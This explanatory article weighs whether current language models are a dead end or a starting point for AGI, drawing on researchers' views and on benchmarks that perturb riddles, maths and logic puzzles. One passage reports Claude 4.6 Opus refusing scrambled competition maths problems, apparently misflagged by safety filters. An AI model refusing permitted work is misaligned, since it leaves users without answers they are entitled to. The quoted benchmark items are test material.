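# Are current language models a dead end or a starting point? Altered problems, unfamiliar data and the limits of the architecture

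## What "dead end" and "starting point" mean in this dispute

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Some researchers see today's models as a starting point that further work can turn into artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across the full range of intellectual tasks. Others call them a dead end and expect AGI to come from something else.

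Much of the evidence comes from altered problems. A model solves a problem, a researcher changes the names, the numbers or one condition, and the model fails. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and now chairman of Google DeepMind, described a related pattern at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He said that systems that win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad can still slip on elementary maths "if you pose the question in a certain way", according to Business Standard's *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*. Whether such failures are evidence against the whole approach or only a stage of it depends on their cause. The cause could be the size of the models, the structure of the network, the way developers train it, or the whole idea of learning from text.

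### How developers build a language model and how it answers

Training starts with text split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, estimates that a typical model learns from about 20 trillion tokens, as reported in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (杨, 2026). Nearly all the text publicly available on the internet amounts to 20 to 30 trillion tokens.

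At each position in that text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". The training program then computes a loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. The program adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that set the strength of its connections) slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves on. This stage is called pre-training. The model picks up grammar and geography to the extent that they help it predict the next token, without anyone programming them in.

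The network is nearly always a transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Within a layer, an operation called attention updates each token's list with information from earlier tokens, and a second operation transforms each list separately. The output of the last layer is used to compute the probabilities for the next token. The number of layers is fixed, so each prediction gets a single pass through the same stack, however hard it is.

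The model writes an answer by predicting one token, appending it to the text and running again on the result. This loop is why a chain of thought, meaning intermediate steps written out before the answer, helps so much. When a model asked for 17 × 24 writes 340, then 68, then 408, each step is small, and its earlier results are in the text it takes as input. A hundred tokens of working also give the model a hundred more passes through its layers.

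Reasoning models are language models trained to write long chains of thought, mostly by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as coding problems. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), explained the basic procedure in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The model takes thousands of steps, sometimes hundreds of thousands, to produce a solution. A grader scores the solution, and that score becomes the training signal for every step. In this basic form, the model learns nothing until the attempt is over. According to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the magazine Transformer, this training accounts for much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, although most of what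 the models know still comes from pre-training.

After training, a model's weights stop changing. In Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026), Hassabis describes models as "kind of frozen and put out into the world". A user can still give the model a document and ask about it, but the model holds the new material in a temporary window of text. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* explains that this window disappears when the conversation ends.

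### Familiar, unfamiliar and altered problems

A model's training distribution is the kinds of examples it was trained on and how often each kind appeared. Suppose a small model learns addition from problems that use numbers of two to five digits, mostly two. A sum of two fifty-digit numbers is out of distribution for that model because the numbers are longer than any in its training examples. A problem can also be out of distribution because it combines familiar parts in a new way.

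The boundary is much harder to draw for a commercial model. Sutskever told Patel that pre-training is "very difficult to reason about" because when a model makes a mistake, its training data may happen to cover that case poorly, which is hard to check. So a claim that a commercial model failed "out of distribution" is often partly a guess about what its developers trained it on.

Researchers alter problems in two ways that are easy to confuse. A simple perturbation leaves the solution method valid. If "Anna has 5 apples and buys 3 more" becomes "Omar has 12 stamps and buys 9 more", addition still gives the answer. A hard perturbation changes the problem so that the original method no longer applies. In the classic river puzzle, a farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage in a boat that holds him and one of the three, which takes seven crossings. If the boat has room for everything, he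 needs only one. The altered puzzle is far easier, but a model that outputs the seven-crossing solution gets it wrong.

A drop in score after a simple perturbation suggests that the model relied on surface features of the problem, or that its training data contained the test problems or close copies of them, which is called contamination. A drop after a hard perturbation suggests that the model matched the problem to a familiar one and applied the usual solution without checking whether its conditions still held. In the talk that Business Standard covered, Hassabis argued that human experts do not typically fail at simpler versions of problems in their own field.

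### Four claims under one phrase

Someone who calls language models a dead end may mean any of four things, which differ greatly in how much they imply discarding.

**More scale alone will not suffice.** On this view, using the same methods with more data, more weights and more computing power will not reach general intelligence. Sutskever agrees. He in effect asked himself whether a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and answered, "I don't think that's true". LeCun's doubts on the point are "more or less consensus", according to Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026), though that is a commentator's impression, not a survey result. The magazine Transformer is more cautious and finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working any time soon.

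The scale claim is compatible with calling language models a starting point, and Hassabis holds both views. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI probably needs one or two more big innovations, perhaps in memory, planning or continual learning (learning that goes on after release). But he was sure that large models like the current ones would be part of AGI, and he explicitly rejected LeCun's "dead end" label. The
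 open question for him was "are they a key component or the only component". In a podcast interview that Transformer quotes, he put the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at about 50%. By October he expected AGI within two to three years, compared with five to ten in January, according to 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, so doubts about scale don't have to go with long timelines.

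Recent history also fits this combination. Developers changed the recipe by adding reinforcement learning on checkable tasks to pre-training, but they kept the language model. Even the most confident statement on the other side is compatible with such changes. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of text models that "it is going to go to AGI" in an April 2026 interview with Kantrowitz (*OpenAI President Greg Brockman*), but he was speaking of models that already combine both kinds of training.

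**The transformer must be changed.** On this view, the fault lies in the structure of the network, and no amount of better training would remove it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic, holds a version of this view. In April 2026 he wrote in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* of "persistent weaknesses around planning, reasoning and generalization". He wants hybrids in which neural networks recognise patterns while classical symbolic programs help with planning and reasoning. He still sees a use for neural networks, and notes that LLMs are "just one form of deep learning". François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles for testing models on unfamiliar tasks, holds a similar view. He argues for combining deep learning with a search over small programs, and co-founded a company in 2025 to build such a system. The question is open inside the large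 laboratories too. Despite Brockman's confidence, OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper, to study new architectures, according to the publication Transformer.

**The training method must be changed.** On this view, the network could stay roughly as it is, but the way it learns is the problem. This is Sutskever's main complaint, and it goes well beyond scale. He says models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. The other practises for 100 hours, also does very well, and will probably have the better career. Today's models are like an extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every available competition problem and then generate more. He also suspects that companies, without quite intending to, design their reinforcement-learning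 tasks to resemble the public tests. That could explain why a model with excellent scores fixes one bug but introduces another, then brings back the first when it fixes the second.

Sutskever's remedy includes a system that keeps learning in use, as a new employee does. Hassabis agrees that continual learning is missing and told Kantrowitz that the technique "has not been cracked yet". Globes reported in August 2026 that SSI was preparing a model whose weights update while it reads, but the report was based on an investor's hint and speculation by outside experts.

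Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, takes the training claim further. His essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argued that general methods backed by computing power beat attempts to copy human thinking, and defenders of scaling often cite it. But in 2025 Sutton argued that a model which imitates human text has no goal in the world and gets no feedback from it, and that machines should learn from their own experience. His former student David Silver has raised over $1 billion to build systems that learn without imitating human data at all, which would keep little of the language model.

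**The whole line must be abandoned.** LeCun comes closest to this position. According to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he told the New Delhi summit that LLMs are a dead end on the path to AGI and that "Generative approaches should be abandoned for real-world understanding". He would build instead on world models, which predict the consequences of actions. He limited his call to abandon generative approaches to real-world understanding, though, and granted in the same speech that LLMs are strong in code, maths and law. According to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, he told Wired that LLMs were becoming "really good at generating code" but would still not lead to human-level intelligence "at all".

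Part of the dispute is about what the goal should be. Hassabis defines AGI as having every cognitive capability that people have, up to inventing a theory like general relativity, and he adds physical skill. Sutskever thinks this standard is too high, since by it "a human being is not an AGI", and would aim for a mind that can learn any job. LeCun dislikes the term and points out that no robot can yet do what a cat can do. Someone could consistently believe that text models will take over most office work but never run a household robot, and would sound like an optimist or a sceptic depending on the question.

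### What each claim implies for altered problems

People who make these claims rarely say how they expect a model to do on a reworded arithmetic problem or an altered puzzle, but their expectations follow fairly directly from the claims.

If the problem is only that scale alone is insufficient, the gap in accuracy between original and altered problems should narrow slowly or level off as models built the same way get larger. It may close once developers add something other than scale. A clear failure in a 2024 model that is absent from a 2026 reasoning model would fit this view well. It would also support a mild form of the training claim, because the training changed, and weaken any argument that the transformer itself was the obstacle.

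If the fault is in the architecture, new names and new numbers of similar size should matter little. Failures should become more common as solutions get longer or more steps depend on one another, and they should persist across changes of data and training method. Marcus cites a pattern like this in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, which models solve with a few discs but fail with many. The clean test is to change the architecture, keep the training the same and see whether the failures go away. Results also depend on whether the model could write a chain of thought or run a program, since either gives it more computation than a single pass through its layers.

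If training is at fault, errors should follow the training distribution. Models would do well on problems for which developers have built practice tasks and poorly on similar problems that are no harder. In a field where models have had heavy practice, simple perturbations would do little damage, but hard perturbations would trigger the practiced solution, as with the farmer's seven crossings. A transformer with the same design but different training should then pass.

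The general form of the abandonment claim implies that repairs do not carry over to new problems. Developers would fix each published failure, the next alteration would expose another, and the gap on freshly invented problems would stay about as wide in each generation. LeCun's version implies much less about altered problems. IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that in Seoul in October 2026 he again said that predicting the next word works very well for programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, and that most information about the physical world is not like that. Nearly all the altered problems in this debate are sums, puzzles and programs, so a model's results on them would neither refute his position nor prove it.

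Brockman's view is the most vulnerable to these tests. If text models are on their way to AGI, the gaps after simple and hard perturbations should both shrink with each generation, including on problems written after a model's training ended. They should eventually be no wider than the gaps people show. Checking this requires human scores on the same altered problems, because a person who knows the river puzzle by heart may also start on the memorized seven-crossing solution.

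## Changing the wording or numbers of a problem while its solution stays the same

A simple perturbation test changes the names or numbers in a problem and compares the model's scores on the two versions. It is hard to make sure that nothing else changed. New numbers can make a calculation harder, and new wording can make a question ambiguous. A model that picks its tokens partly at random may also answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. The tester has to rule out these explanations before attributing a lower score to the model's reasoning.

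### Building a test from one riddle

*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) bases its test on a riddle called the Alice in Wonderland (AIW) problem: Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is M + 1, because his sisters are Alice's sisters plus Alice herself. The number of brothers is irrelevant.

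The two sentences form a template, and each choice of N and M gives a variant. The main experiments used four.

| Variant | Brothers | Sisters | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

No number exceeds seven, so the arithmetic is equally trivial in all four variants. The only other difference is that two of them mention the sisters before the brothers, which should not matter to anyone who understands the question.

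The researchers tested each variant with three different instructions. One just asked for a solution, one told the model to think carefully and check its work, and one allowed only the final answer. A failure that appeared under only one instruction might have been caused by that instruction. A fixed answer format let a program collect the results. For models with low scores, the researchers also read the replies by hand, because some replies reached the right number through mistakes that cancelled out.

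A single attempt is weak evidence, so they ran at least 30 trials for each combination of model, variant and instruction, and 60 in many cases. If the true rate of correct answers is p, the standard error of the rate measured over n trials is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 60 trials, this is at most about 0.065, when p is 0.5. The standard error of the difference between two variants is then √2 times as large, about 0.09, so chance alone would rarely push them more than 0.2 apart. A swing from near 0 to near 1 is roughly ten standard errors, which is too large to put down to chance.

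An average over the variants can hide such a swing. Suppose one model scores 1, 1, 1 and 0 on four variants, while another scores 0.75 on each. Both average 0.75. The second model sometimes errs on every variant, but a user could fix most of these errors by asking nine times and taking the majority answer, which would be right about 95% of the time if the errors are independent. The first model fails on one variant every time, so asking again would not help. A benchmark with only one version of each question can't distinguish the two.

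Nezhurina and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, which makes the swings look larger than the underlying change in the model. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, and a setting of 0.1 in effect raises every probability to the tenth power and rescales. If a reply hinged on one choice between a right token at 55% and a wrong one at 45%, the right one would come out about 88% of the time. If the two probabilities were reversed, it would come out only 12% of the time. A modest shift inside the model can therefore turn mostly right answers into mostly wrong ones. The researchers report that other settings did not change the main pattern, and a model that starts failing because Alice has four sisters instead of one is unreliable in any case. But the size of the swing is a poor guide to how far the model was from the right answer.

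### Where the models went wrong

Most models released up to mid-2024 did badly on AIW. With the two instructions that let models show their working, GPT-4o averaged 59% correct over the four variants, Claude 3 Opus 51% and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 48%. No other model exceeded 40%. Llama 3 70B, which solved 93% of GSM8K, a standard set of primary-school word problems, got about 5% of its AIW answers right.

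GPT-4's average score hides a large difference between versions of the problem. It was right nearly every time when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost never when she had four sisters and one brother. In the second case the usual wrong answer was 4, the number of sisters given in the text. GPT-4o also gave 4 more often than the correct 5, so a majority vote would have selected the wrong number. In one reply, Claude 3 Opus correctly noted that all of Alice's sisters are also her brother's sisters, but it forgot to count Alice herself, concluded that he has as many sisters as she does, and claimed to have double-checked.

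To check whether the models failed because they could not parse the sentence or handle family relations, the researchers kept the opening sentence and changed the question. They asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. Models that had scored near 0 on AIW did well on these control problems, and the large swings mostly disappeared.

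The question about girls is the best control, because its answer is also M + 1. As in AIW, the solver has to realise that Alice is a girl and add her to her sisters, but doesn't have to take the brother's viewpoint and see Alice as one of his sisters. The failure on AIW therefore lies in that change of viewpoint or in combining it with the other steps, so it is a failure of reasoning rather than of reading. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models do not recognise the same structure from one variant to the next. This fits the results, though it doesn't explain why the problem is so much easier with one sister than with four.

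### The rise and fall of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

AIW appeared in May 2024. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, and it scored close to 1 on all four variants. It also did well when Bob replaced Alice.

They then tried a related problem that had not been public before the model's release. Alice and Bob are sister and brother, Alice has three sisters, and Bob has six brothers. How many brothers does Alice have? She has seven, Bob and his six brothers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy collapsed on this problem, even though the reasoning is almost the same as before.

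Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that some models' training data contained AIW problems. To test whether that could produce this pattern, they further trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that scored near 0 on AIW, on examples generated from the AIW template mixed with ordinary instruction data. Its accuracy rose to nearly 1 on most AIW variants, and it handled the version with Bob in Alice's place, but it still did poorly on the problem with both Alice and Bob.

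So contamination alone can produce the pattern. The experiment can't show that it happened at Anthropic, and the few weeks between the two releases left little time for the problem to enter pre-training, though it could have entered at a later stage of training. Either way, a high score on the original AIW stopped being good evidence once the problem was public.

### The earlier test from Apple

A better-known test of this kind is GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in 2024. They turned GSM8K problems into templates and generated new versions from them, including some with an irrelevant clause added. For example, if Omar has 12 stamps and buys 9 more, 5 of which are slightly torn, he still has 21 stamps, but a model may subtract the 5 even though the tears don't affect the count.

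Later researchers disagree about what GSM-Symbolic found. Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LINGOLY-TOO*, cite it for "sharp drops under minor perturbations". Nezhurina and colleagues object that strong models' accuracy hardly dropped when only the template's details changed. By their comparison, GPT-4o's accuracy varied by 0.07 across versions of GSM-Symbolic, compared with 0.67 on AIW. Even the small Llama 3 8B averaged above 0.69 on GSM-Symbolic but stayed below 0.15 on AIW. The models' scores on the original GSM8K also fell well within the range of their scores on the altered versions.

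Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that developers had trained these models on so much material resembling GSM8K that the test could no longer expose a weakness. That may be right, but a model that had learned to solve primary-school word problems would produce the same figures. The objection also mostly doesn't apply to adding an irrelevant clause, since that change gives the solver something new to ignore.

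### Reasoning models on the same riddles

For reasoning models, the researchers replaced the two family problems that were already public with three others. AIW Friends replaces siblings with friends who all know one another and have no other friends, and the question is how many female friends one of Alice's male friends has. The answer is again M + 1. AIW+ is a longer problem about counting cousins on both sides of a family. In Colleague Circles, Matilda belongs to two groups of colleagues.

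Reasoning models did much better than conventional ones. The largest conventional models averaged well below 0.2 across the three problems, while most reasoning models with 32 billion weights averaged between 0.3 and 0.6. But those scores look surprisingly low beside the same models' results on much harder mathematics. The table shows a selection, with MATH-500 and AIME 2024 as the standard tests, both made up of advanced high-school or competition problems.

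| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIW Friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 0.890 | 0.647 | 0.698 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.973 | 0.798 | 0.588 |
| o1-mini | 0.900 | 0.636 | 0.529 |
| R1-Distilled-Llama-70B | 0.945 | 0.700 | 0.537 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 0.943 | 0.726 | 0.003 |

DeepSeek-R1 solved 97% of MATH-500 but was right only 59% of the time on an AIW riddle about friends that requires no mathematics beyond adding one. The small s1.1 model did better on the riddle, although it is an existing Qwen model trained on just 1,000 worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, none of them related to AIW. The transformer architecture stayed the same, so at least part of the earlier weakness came from training.

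R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B complicates this because it scored almost zero, even though it is the same size, comes from the same Qwen family and also learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Differences in training could explain the gap. But the score is below even the 0.107 of a similar model with 7 billion weights, which is strange enough that it would be worth checking whether the prompt or answer format caused it.

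OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini did best, averaging above 70% correct. Nevertheless, their accuracy varied considerably on Colleague Circles, where the variants differ in a single number, although Nezhurina and colleagues describe the two models' fluctuations as weak. o3-mini was right more than 90% of the time when Alice had one female colleague and less than 10% of the time when she had six. The rate for o1-preview fell from above 80% to below 60%. The researchers could not rule out contamination for either model because OpenAI does not publish its training data.

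The study appeared in January 2026 but tested no model released that year. OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025. The results can therefore show that the first reasoning models had the weakness, but not whether newer models still have it.

### Scrambled text and the problem of reading

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested 2026 models on altered problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. The mathematics stayed the same, but the text was rewritten in 13 ways, each of which a short program can reverse exactly. When the text had to be decoded, the prompt included an explanation of the rule and instructions to recover the original problem before solving it.

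Some of the changes insert "not not" before numbers and adjectives, replace words with their opposites and supply a glossary, or wrap terms in meaningless codes. Others interleave two problems by line, word or character, with an instruction to solve only one. Another group reverses the order of the sentences, of the words or of the letters within each word. The last four arrange the text on a grid in a zigzag, around the edge of a rectangle, back and forth along the rows, or down and up the columns.

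The researchers sampled eight answers per problem from each of three commercial models and sixteen from each of five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the open-weight models, it fell by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, though the paper's abstract gives the largest average drop as 54%.

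Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to hide forbidden instructions. Refusals are a problem for users, but they don't show that the model couldn't do the mathematics.

The type of change mattered a great deal for the open-weight models. All the models did fairly well when words were altered. The large drops in accuracy came from changes that break words into separate characters or rearrange the text. Changing only the reading direction of the 2024 problems, from back and forth along rows to down and up columns, lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 99% to 65% and Qwen3's from 16% to about 1%.

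This looks like a failure to read. A common word is often a single token, but writing it vertically puts its letters on different lines, and the model has to reassemble them before it can begin the mathematics. The researchers call the decoding trivial for a person with pen and paper, but they tested no people. Copying several hundred characters accurately out of a zigzag is tedious, and losing one digit can make the answer wrong.

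The limit of 32,000 tokens per answer may also have lowered the scores, because the researchers counted unfinished answers as wrong. On the rectangle task, Nemotron-7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average and solved nothing, so many of its attempts probably hit the limit. But the limit can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3 averaged only 13,000 tokens on the column task and still scored about 1%.

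Golikov and colleagues conclude that the open models' reasoning is overfitted to standard formatting. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, that these models often fail when they must both decode a text and solve the problem in it. Scoring the recovered text separately from the final answer would show which step failed. The researchers recognised this difficulty and ran a second experiment, in which models solved several unscrambled problems in a row. Even without separate scoring, the commercial models' drops of 3% and 8% show that at least these two systems did not depend much on the usual presentation of an AIME problem, because solving a scrambled problem requires both steps.

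### Rewritten logic and disguised languages

An alteration can also add steps to a problem while keeping its meaning. In *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*, Borah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) rewrote logic questions, family relations, number series and directions into equivalent but less direct forms. On their 1,108 questions, performance dropped by an average of 47% for GPT-4o, 27% for GPT-5 and 22% for o4-mini, a reasoning model. They conclude that current models parse questions "without deep understanding".

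The drops are large and affect even a model as recent as GPT-5, but questions with the same meaning are not always equally hard. If a puzzle replaces "his grandfather" with "the father of one of his parents", the answer stays the same but the solver has another link to follow. AIW avoids this problem because every variant has the same number of steps. A longer chain of relations could be harder for people too, so human scores on the rewritten questions would help in judging the drops.

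Khouja and colleagues did collect human scores. Their benchmark uses 82 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad. Students get words or sentences in an unfamiliar language, with translations, and have to work out the grammar. A language model may already know the language. GPT-5, for example, can translate Welsh without studying the examples. The researchers therefore disguised each language by consistently swapping its letters.

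Careless letter swaps would make the puzzle unsolvable. In Turkish, the suffix meaning "without" is -siz, -suz, -süz or -sız, depending on the last vowel before it. Each form follows a particular pair of vowels, so specialists wrote swapping rules that kept those pairs together. Two International Linguistics Olympiad medallists then checked a sample of the altered puzzles and confirmed that the same reasoning steps still solved them.

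The best score was about 0.59 on the original puzzles and 0.48 on the disguised ones, where GPT-5 came first. Memorised answers do not seem to be the main reason for the drop, because scores fell by a similar amount on five 2025 puzzles that were still unpublished at the time.

The possibility that models misread the disguised text is harder to rule out. Unusual letter sequences break into unfamiliar tokens, so the researchers made one model, Aya-23-35B, process the puzzle language letter by letter. Its score on disguised puzzles did not improve, but it had scored below 0.09 even on the originals, so the experiment could show little.

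Knowledge of the languages is a better-supported explanation. When the researchers removed the information needed to solve the puzzles, GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions, compared with 2% of the disguised ones. In one case it produced the correct Welsh translation. Among the harder puzzles, scores also tended to drop more for languages with more speakers. The original scores therefore overstated how well the models worked out rules from examples.

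To compare models with people, the researchers randomly gave 172 people either the original or the disguised version of one of six relatively easy puzzles. People's performance fell by 5.7% on the disguised versions. On the same six puzzles, the average model score fell from 0.45 to 0.37, but the reasoning models' scores fell by only 5.8%, about as much as people's. Six easy puzzles are a small basis for a general claim, and GPT-5 scored just 31% on the hardest level of the full benchmark.

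Khouja and colleagues also scored each model by its worst result across the versions of a question, which lowered GPT-5's score from 0.48 to 0.29. They treat this drop as a sign that its reasoning is brittle, but some drop is unavoidable. A model that answers each version correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all six disguised versions of a one-part question right only 53% of the time. Telling brittleness apart from occasional errors requires repeated trials on each version, as in the AIW experiments.

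## Changing a familiar problem so that its known solution no longer works

A hard perturbation, such as giving the river-crossing farmer a boat with room for everything, can leave most of a famous problem's wording intact. If the original appeared many times in a model's training data, the usual answer may still be the most probable continuation, because the changed detail has to outweigh all the wording that stayed the same.

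If this explanation is right, models should do worse on the altered problem than on the original, even if the altered one is easier. Their wrong answers should often be the right answers to the original. A model that has learned the original more thoroughly should fail more often on the altered version, and moving the altered problem to an unfamiliar setting should make failure less likely.

In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. This seems impossible until the solver realises that Sunday is the name of his horse. If the riddle is changed so that he rides out on Monday, there is nothing to explain, because Monday is the day after Sunday. A solver who still says the horse is called Sunday is giving the answer to the original riddle.

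### Thirty riddles without the trick

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tests nine models on 30 riddles from the internet, including the cowboy riddle, and on altered versions with a few words changed so that a literal answer is enough. Each model answered all 60 questions ten times, which gave 5,400 responses.

None of the models used extended thinking, a long chain of thought before the answer. The researchers explicitly switched it off only for Qwen3.5 and left the other models on their default settings. They asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. The results therefore describe quick answers rather than the models' best performance.

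On average the models solved 84.9% of the original riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones. The table gives the percentages for each model. The last column comes from a memory test in which the models received the first 40% of each original riddle and had to continue it word for word.

| Model | Original riddles correct | Altered riddles correct | Originals completed almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
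| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 46.1 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0 | 39.3 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5 | 50.7 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 | 10 |

The contrast between the top models is sharper in a statistical model that accounts for differences in riddle difficulty. By its estimates, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 98.8% to 30.1%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 97.8% to 91.1%.

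In 90.8% of the errors on altered riddles, the model made the predicted mistake of supplying a trick where none was needed. The scoring was lenient and accepted unexpected answers that made sense. For example, a model could say that the horse was called Sunday, as long as the cowboy left on the day Monday.

The memory test also supports this explanation. Models that could recite more of the riddles solved more of the originals. For an individual riddle, a one-standard-deviation increase in recall multiplied the odds of solving the original by 1.43 and the odds of solving the altered version by 0.76. A 50% chance would become about 59% on the original and 43% on the altered version. The analysis adjusted for riddle difficulty and overall model ability, so neither easily explains the pattern.

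But a model can know a riddle by heart and still solve an altered version of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each recited 13 of the 30 riddles, yet Gemini still solved most of the altered ones. Both models are presumably transformers, so the wide gap between them in solving altered riddles suggests a difference in training or settings rather than in architecture.

### People who did not know the answers

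Fascendini and colleagues gave the same riddles to 100 adults at Princeton University. Each person answered three original and three altered riddles on paper, with no time limit. The participants solved 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered ones, the reverse of the models' pattern. They gave trick answers to 11.6% of the altered riddles, compared with 49.7% for the models.

The comparison is less fair than it looks, because most participants probably didn't know the original riddles. The researchers discarded eight answers because the participant already knew the riddle, and people failed half of the originals. Someone who has never heard that the horse is called Sunday can't be misled by remembering it. The experiment shows that people read an unfamiliar question literally, but it doesn't show that someone who has known the riddle since childhood would notice the word Monday. A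 better test would teach people the original riddles first, then mix in altered ones a week later.

It would also help to know how many people fall for the altered riddles under those conditions. The participants got about one in five wrong even without a remembered answer to mislead them.

### Famous puzzles made trivial

A year earlier, in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) did something similar with 97 well-known logic puzzles. They edited each one as little as possible to make the answer obvious, and called the results "unpuzzles".

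In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. If only one colour remains, the other two counts are both 0, so their difference is 0. The differences at the start are 2, 2 and 4, and steps of 3 can't bring any of them to 0, so the chameleons can't all end up the same colour.

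If there are 15 purple chameleons at the start instead of 13, no argument about differences is necessary, because each purple one can meet a yellow one, and after these 15 meetings all 47 are maroon.

Every model did worse on the trivial versions. GPT-4o fell from 75.3% to 19.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 93.8% to 62.9%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from 87.6% to 74.2%. Human graders read most of the models' solutions. In 31 of GPT-4o's 97 answers and 22 of those by o1, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, the final answer was wrong and the solution was almost identical to the original puzzle's.

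For 64 puzzles with easily checked answers, the researchers also moved the trivial version to a new setting. The chameleons became football fans who switch to the third team when they meet a rival. A model that solves the football version can evidently do the reasoning. The table shows the percentage correct for five of the nine models.

| Model | Original puzzle | Trivial version | Trivial version in a new setting |
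|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models improved when the setting changed, so resemblance to the famous puzzle was part of the problem, though not always the larger part. GPT-4o recovered 19 of the 25 points it had lost, but o1 recovered only 9 of 27. Perhaps o1 still recognised the disguised puzzles, or perhaps some of the "trivial" questions were unclear, in which case moving them to a football ground would not help. On these 64 puzzles o3 lost nothing, although its drop on the full set shows that it was still partly affected.

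*Phantom Recall* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants with different answers. The leading models reportedly had near-perfect accuracy on the originals. On the variants, o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. The models often answered a variant with the stock solution to the original, which the researchers call phantom recall.

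Some of the variants seem harder than the originals, so the drop is difficult to interpret. In one, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using the bridge or getting its fur wet. The usual answer, that the river is frozen, no longer fits the weather. In a multiple-choice version, the solver must choose whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald, and baldness is presumably the intended answer. A solver who had never heard the original could easily miss this new trick. A wrong answer here, unlike one on the chameleon puzzle, could therefore come from ordinary difficulty rather than misplaced memory of the original.

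### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026 a question spread on social media: if I want to wash my car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should I walk or drive? All four assistants in the original post recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. The company Opper AI then tested 53 models, and only five answered correctly every time.

This question is based on a familiar type of question rather than a famous riddle. When someone asks whether to walk or drive a short distance, the sensible answer is nearly always to walk. Here, the changed detail is the unstated requirement that the car must come along.

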